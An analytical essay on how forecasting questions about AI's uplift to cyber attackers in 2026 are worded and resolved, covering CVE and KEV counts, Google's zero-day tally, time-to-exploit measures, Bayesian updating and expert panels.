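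Two sources report different figures for FIRST's forecast of all new CVEs in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673. The *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* gives 43,757 as FIRST's February figure, so anyone scoring the forecast would first have to work out which number to use. Both were far too low. The year's total rose from about 70,000 at the end of September to 100,000 on 18 November, or about 600 a day. At that pace, it would end the year near 126,000, above the top of the 90% interval.

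Forecasters did better over a single month. In the Metaculus question on July's KEV additions, the crowd gave a 27% chance to the range of 23 to 27 and a 22% chance to anything higher. The actual figure was 26.

An official number doesn't prevent arguments either. *CyberSecurity*, MrBeastly's question on the prediction market Manifold, asked how much the number of published CVEs would increase in 2025. The CVE Program published the final figures, but traders still called in a moderator because they had to work out how the increase matched the percentages and values in the answer options.

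### Will Google count more than 100 zero-days?

> Will Google Threat Intelligence Group report more than 100 zero-days exploited in the wild in 2026? The question resolves according to the total in the group's annual zero-day review for 2026, expected in March 2027.

This will very probably resolve Yes. An average that rounds to 11 a month means at least 84 zero-days by the end of August. Google would need only 17 more in the last four months, and even at the 2025 rate it would find about 30. The main risk is that the annual review uses stricter criteria than the September report.

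The answer was much less obvious at the start of the year. Charrier and colleagues wrote in March that the count seemed to be stabilising between 60 and 100.

The wording leaves "in 2026" open to dispute. Google counts flaws by disclosure date, so one that attackers used in December 2026 and the vendor disclosed in January would count for 2027. The question also doesn't cover what happens if Google merges its list with another one again.

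This question is a weak test of whether AI made attackers more capable, since better detection or more trading of exploits could also produce a Yes. It can't show whether any attacker used AI, and it is a very poor measure of harm because each flaw counts once, however much damage it does.

### Will CISA add more than 300 flaws to the KEV catalog?

> Will CISA add more than 300 vulnerabilities to its KEV catalog in 2026? This resolves by counting the entries with a 2026 listing date in the last data file CISA publishes that year.

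CISA passed 300 in November, so only a mass removal of entries could prevent a Yes. The wording specifies a file because removals can matter when a count is close to the threshold. Cyble's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Surged 20% in 2025* (2026) gives 245 additions for 2025 and says CISA removed at least one flaw for insufficient evidence of exploitation. The catalog also grew by 245 entries that year, from 1,239 to 1,484, so the 245 figure appears to leave out the removed flaw. A question on "more than 245 additions" could have resolved either way, depending on whether a flaw that CISA added and then removed still counted.

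The answer to this question would also be weak evidence about capability. The count includes n-days, where GTIG expects AI to help most, but it also depends on how CISA gathers evidence. SecurityWeek quotes CISA as saying it has bought subscriptions to threat-intelligence services, some with data from honeypots. Another subscription could raise the count. KBY Technologies says a sharp slowdown in additions without a drop in attacks would suggest a change in how CISA works. The same should apply to a sharp increase that nobody has matched to more attacks.

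### Will attackers exploit a larger share of new flaws?

> Will the ratio of KEV additions to newly published CVEs be higher in 2026 than in 2025? The question resolves on year-end data from CISA and the CVE Program.

This question is heading for a clear No. The ratio was 0.51% in 2025 (245 ÷ 48,185) and at most 0.32% in late November 2026 (324 ÷ 100,000). CISA would have needed over 500 additions to match the 2025 ratio.

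As in the first nine months, the number of exploited flaws gives a Yes and the share gives a No. The No is less informative because the denominator depends heavily on who assigns CVEs. Trend Micro notes that the Linux kernel's developers assign one to nearly every bug fix. Of their more than 5,800 CVEs, about 0.02% have been exploited, which is about one flaw. Assigning another 5,800 such CVEs would lower the exploited share without making anyone safer.

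The numerator is just as open to argument. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* found that 94% of the CVEs with evidence of exploitation were not in the KEV catalog. Trend Micro cites a FIRST estimate that attackers eventually exploit around 5% of all CVEs, ten times the ratio in the question. Mosk, who combined CISA's catalog with VulnCheck's, found that attackers exploited about 1% within three months of publication. A question about "the exploited share" that didn't name a list could have had any of these rates as its baseline.

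The question is meant to measure attackers' capability, but defenders' use of AI makes a No more likely. If AI helped defenders disclose ten times as many flaws and attackers exploit twice as many, the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited would fall by 80%.

### Will attackers exploit n-days twice as fast?

> Will the mean time from patch to first known exploitation be at most half as long for n-days disclosed in 2026 as for those disclosed in 2025? The question resolves by the time-to-exploit figures in M-Trends 2027.

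Of the questions based on counts or dates, this one comes closest to the mechanism by which AI is supposed to help attackers. It probably can't be resolved, because Mandiant's published average includes zero-days and there is no sign that it will publish a separate one for n-days. The overall average can't be used instead, because it is −7 days, and halving it to −3.5 days would mean later exploitation.

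Rapid7's figures could be used to resolve the question, but its mean may measure how long CISA took to list a flaw, which would be a different question. That mean fell 53%, from 61.0 days in 2024 to 28.5 in 2025, so the same question asked a year earlier would have resolved Yes before Mythos was available to anyone outside Anthropic.

A less obvious problem is that the data can't yet include slow exploitation of recent flaws. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a median time-to-exploit of nearly 550 days for flaws published in 2019 to 2021 and 3 to 11 days for those published in 2024 to 2026. It also fits a curve to the medians that drops below one day in 2026 and reaches one hour in 2030. But the data end on 1 July 2026, so a flaw published in 2026 could have a recorded time-to-exploit of six months at most, while the 2019 to 2021 flaws were tracked for at least four and a half years.

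Suppose attackers exploit four n-days 2, 10, 50 and 300 days after their patches. The mean is 90.5 days. Someone who calculates it 60 days after the patches sees only the first three, with a mean of 20.7 days. The mean appears to have fallen by 77%, although the attackers are no faster. Some of the fall that *Certifying Ghosts* reports must come from this effect, but probably not all, since other evidence shows exploitation speeding up before 2024.

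The source of the dates also matters. *Certifying Ghosts* repeats its analysis with dates based on when exploit code appeared, and the mean crosses each threshold earlier than with catalog dates. A question that said only "time-to-exploit" could therefore resolve Yes on one set of dates and No on the other.

### Will anyone report an AI-developed zero-day used on real victims?

> Before 1 January 2027, will GTIG, CISA or the UK's National Cyber Security Centre report that an attacker developed a zero-day exploit with AI and used it against real victims in 2026?

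No report described so far clearly qualifies, so the question will probably resolve No. GTIG's May 2026 case meets the AI requirement, but Google may have stopped the attack before it began, and there is no public evidence of a victim. The automated framework that Markovic covered in November attacked flaws that already had patches.

A trader who wanted a Yes in May could still have pointed to GTIG's ambiguous wording or to the headline that described the exploit as "in the wild". The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* said that Google stopped the attack before it started. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, also reports that the attack was stopped, but its summary is AI-generated. A question that accepted "credible media reports" could have resolved either way based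 on the same GTIG report.

The draft question could borrow some wording from existing ones. The RAND Forecasting Initiative explicitly excluded attacks that defenders blocked before they caused disruption. Its rule on attribution was looser. It accepted the major security firms it named "or similar established firms", so someone has to decide which firms are similar. A Manifold market on whether an AI agent would discover a vulnerability by itself needed a clarification in February 2026 that it would resolve Yes if the agent did the core work of finding the flaw, even if a human filed the CVE report. The draft question needs a similar rule for exploits, because "developed with AI" could cover anything from an agent that found the flaw and wrote the code to a chatbot that tidied a finished script.

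A Yes would establish that at least one attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. It would show that AI had increased the attacker's capability only if the attacker couldn't have made or bought the exploit without AI. A single case would also show little about total harm.

### How far should a Yes move a forecaster?

Under Bayes' rule, the answer depends on how likely a Yes is if AI gave attackers a large uplift and how likely a Yes is if it did not.

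P(uplift | Yes) = P(Yes | uplift) × P(uplift) ÷ [P(Yes | uplift) × P(uplift) + P(Yes | no uplift) × P(no uplift)]

Take a forecaster who starts at 50%. The inputs below are illustrative and don't come from data.

| Evidence | P(Yes) with uplift | P(Yes) without uplift | Belief after Yes | Belief after No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high count | 0.7 | 0.45 | 61% | 35% |
| A report of an AI-developed zero-day used on victims | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 31% |

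For the high count, the calculation is 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.225) = 0.61. A Yes raises the forecaster's probability of uplift by only 11 percentage points because a high count would be quite likely even without uplift. The report raises it much more because it would be rare without uplift.

Both results depend mostly on the probability of a Yes without uplift, which is another form of the missing term in the uplift formula. A sceptic could argue that 0.45 is too high because, on its current figures, Google had never counted more than 100 zero-days in a year. If the probability were 0.2, a Yes would move belief to 78%. The defence of 0.45 is that defenders' AI, changes in disclosure and the exploit trade could all have raised the count in 2026, so past counts aren't a good guide to a year without uplift.

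The 0.1 probability of such a report without uplift is even more doubtful. Programmers of all kinds now write code with AI, and criminals who could have written an exploit themselves may still use a model to save time. If the probability without uplift were 0.4, a Yes would raise the probability of uplift only to 60%, about the same as the high count would.

Several Yes answers can't be combined as if they were independent. Many zero-days appear on both the Google and KEV lists, so a second Yes from those two questions should count for less than the first. Two Yes answers would give 71% if the questions were independent and both had the probabilities in the first row, but the overlap means they should give less.

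As 2026 seems likely to end with a high count and no qualifying report, a forecaster should also consider the two together. If they are independent given the truth about uplift, the illustrative inputs give

(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.9) = 0.41

The forecaster would end up slightly less convinced of uplift than at the start, even though the year had a record number of zero-days. This result should probably not be taken too seriously, because attackers can hide their use of AI, which may explain the lack of a report. But it shows that someone who looked only at the question that resolved Yes would draw the wrong conclusion from the same inputs.

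### Repairs to the wording

The simplest repair is to name the edition of a report, such as "the first annual review that covers 2026." This would prevent the kind of confusion that arose when Google's count for 2022 went from 36 or 41 to 63. It fixes the answer at a number that everyone expects to change, which is acceptable because forecasters can predict a first estimate as well as a final one, and revisions since the merger have been small. Naming the edition doesn't help if Google changes its method in that edition, so the question would also need a clause that cancels it if Google says the new total is not comparable with the old ones.

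A waiting period allows time for late discoveries. Google's 2023 total rose from 97 to 100 over two years, and evidence of exploitation takes much longer to appear for some flaws than for others. Mosk found that, for exploited flaws in the products of firms with early access to Mythos, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation was zero days. For flaws in Chinese firms' products, it was 175 days. A 90-day wait would catch 76% of the known exploited flaws in the first group but only 38% in the second.

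The cost is delay. If a question about 2026 resolves in 2028, the AI systems it concerns will be long out of date. Equal short windows are a good compromise, because both years then lose roughly the same share of slow cases. Mosk used windows of 30, 60 and 90 days and left out any flaw that had not been public for the full window. The speed question could do the same:

> Among flaws published from January to September that attackers first exploited 1 to 90 days after publication, will the share exploited within 7 days be at least 15 percentage points higher in 2026 than in 2025? The question resolves using the first evidence of exploitation in CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogs as of 31 December of each year.

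This version can be resolved, leaves out zero-days and doesn't depend on a few slow cases. The 15 points are only an example, and a writer should first check how much the share varied in earlier years. Equal windows don't correct for defenders detecting attacks sooner in the second year. VulnCheck's honeypots and the European reporting duty could both speed up detection in 2026.

Questions should also name a fallback source in case the original disappears, as Zerodium's price list did. Forecasting platforms can close too. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has ended, and its site is now a read-only archive. But keeping the original threshold with a fallback source can reverse the answer. ENISA's list had only 92 entries in total at the end of November, so using it for the KEV question would change the answer from Yes to No. VulnCheck's list is much larger than CISA's, so using it could have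 the opposite effect.

A writer could instead set the threshold as a percentage increase over the fallback's own 2025 total. That requires past versions of the list, and according to 0dayNews, ENISA and CIRCL keep no public history. Even with a history, two lists can grow at different rates for reasons unrelated to attacks. Cancelling the question is often better than resolving it with a source that measures something else.

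Finally, a threshold can come from past variation instead of a round number. Google's latest totals for 2022 to 2025 have a mean of about 83 and a standard deviation of about 16, so two standard deviations above the mean is 115. With only four years of data, a 95% prediction interval for the next year is much wider:

82.75 ± 3.18 × 15.9 × √(1 + 1/4) = about 26 to 139

At 11 a month, Google would count 132 zero-days in 2026, and the question would resolve Yes with a threshold of 115 but No with a threshold of 139. For the KEV catalog, the same method applied to 2023 to 2025 gives an upper limit of about 374. CISA would have to add 51 flaws after 27 November to exceed that limit, and at November's rate it would add about 53.

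Such a range helps writers avoid treating an ordinary swing as news. It can't show what caused a larger one, such as in 2021, when the count rose far outside its earlier range partly because of Apple and Google's new labels. It also doesn't account for kinds of change that haven't happened yet. Still, a writer who calculates the range will see that "more than 100" was a low threshold for evidence of anything unusual.

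### Comparing groups that AI should affect differently

A better approach is to compare two groups, one of which AI should affect more. Anything that raises both by the same proportion then cancels out. Mosk's study is the best example, because Anthropic decided which firms got early access and barred Chinese firms altogether. Mosk also checked the method by pretending that the programme had started a year earlier, and found practically no effect on disclosures, as expected.

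When the analysis used real access dates, exploitation fell mainly for zero-days. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to large firms elsewhere. This is consistent with defenders finding flaws before attackers did, so it is a result about defenders. Nobody has a list of which attackers have access to a model, so a forecaster has to group attackers by how much AI is likely to help them.

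N-days and zero-days are one such pair. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicted that AI would become better at turning disclosures into exploits, while organisations would remain slow to install patches. If GTIG is right that attackers may find this easier than discovering new zero-days, n-days should grow faster:

relative growth = (n-days in 2026 ÷ n-days in 2025) ÷ (zero-days in 2026 ÷ zero-days in 2025)

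On GTIG's rounded monthly figures, the growth factor for n-days divided by that for zero-days is (7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (11 ÷ 8), or about 2.0. The annual review's count of 90 zero-days for 2025 would leave 127 − 90 = 37 n-days that year, or 3.1 a month. At 11 zero-days a month, the first eight months of 2026 had 141 − 88 = 53 n-days, or 6.6 a month. The ratio is then (6.6 ÷ 3.1) ÷ (11 ÷ 7.5), or about 1.5. Both ratios are above 1, as the AI explanation predicts. A question on whether n-days would grow faster than zero-days would probably resolve Yes, and that would be more informative than a Yes on either total.

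But the surge in disclosures also gave attackers more n-days to choose from, while it didn't create zero-days in the same way. N-days could therefore have pulled ahead even if nobody had used AI to write an exploit. Comparing hard n-days with easy ones would deal with this, because the surge supplies both kinds. AI should have a larger effect on flaws that take an expert weeks to exploit, like the one in Fortinet's VPN software, than on those that need one line in a web request. Someone would have to rate each flaw's difficulty before knowing whether attackers had exploited it, which is a lot of work but feasible for a few hundred flaws.

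Another possible comparison is between criminals and states. Criminals tend to be short of exploits, while states can draw on stockpiles, so AI should raise the criminals' count more. GTIG attributed nine zero-days to financially motivated groups in 2025. Even if that number doubled to 18, the Poisson z would be only 9 ÷ √27, or 1.7, before any allowance for extra variation. A broker who sold a few government exploits to ransomware gangs would also produce the same pattern. Pooling several years would help with the small numbers, but telling bought exploits from home-made ones would require captured exploit code. This comparison seems much less promising than the one within n-days.

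### Conditional questions and expert panels

In paired conditional questions, forecasters predict the same quantity under two different conditions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes how the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used such questions for cybercrime between May and June 2026. Experts predicted the losses that victims would report to the FBI if AI progressed slowly by 2030, and if it progressed rapidly. Reported losses for 2025 were nearly $21 billion.

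| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

The figures are median forecasts. The difference between them is an estimate of how much harm faster AI progress would add, which no count of vulnerabilities provides. It doesn't compare a world with AI to one without, since criminals have AI in both scenarios. Many respondents also expected the losses to come from deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, so we can infer little about exploits from the difference.

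Only one of the two worlds will happen, so nobody can ever check the difference between them. A forecaster could predict the actual losses well and be completely wrong about the other world. The worlds may also differ in ways that AI didn't cause, such as how much governments spend on security. Scoring the forecasts for the world that does happen would at least identify people whose judgement deserves some trust. For exploits, forecasters could estimate how many n-days attackers will exploit within a week of disclosure if a model as capable as Mythos has open weights by a given date, and how many if none does. That condition is easier to verify than "rapid progress", though forecasters would still have to guess what attackers would have done without the model.

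An expert panel could make that guess openly after the event. For example, a question could resolve Yes if at least 7 of 11 experts, named in advance, judged that AI had at least doubled the number of working exploits that criminals made in 2026. Unlike a count, this addresses uplift directly. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* used a small pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to estimate a risk for which historical data are a poor guide. The survey took place in 2025, before Mythos, so it shows how quickly expert estimates can go out of date.

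The drawback is that people would be forecasting what 11 experts will say, and the experts may have no better evidence than anyone else. If they mostly read the same GTIG reports, a vote of 7 to 4 would only summarize their impressions of those reports. A panel would be much more useful if model providers and incident responders let it examine logs and captured exploits in confidence. It could then compare what attackers did with what people without AI managed in controlled trials, and publish each member's estimate and reasoning. If companies refuse to share that evidence, the question should be cancelled, because the panel would only be guessing what would have happened without AI.
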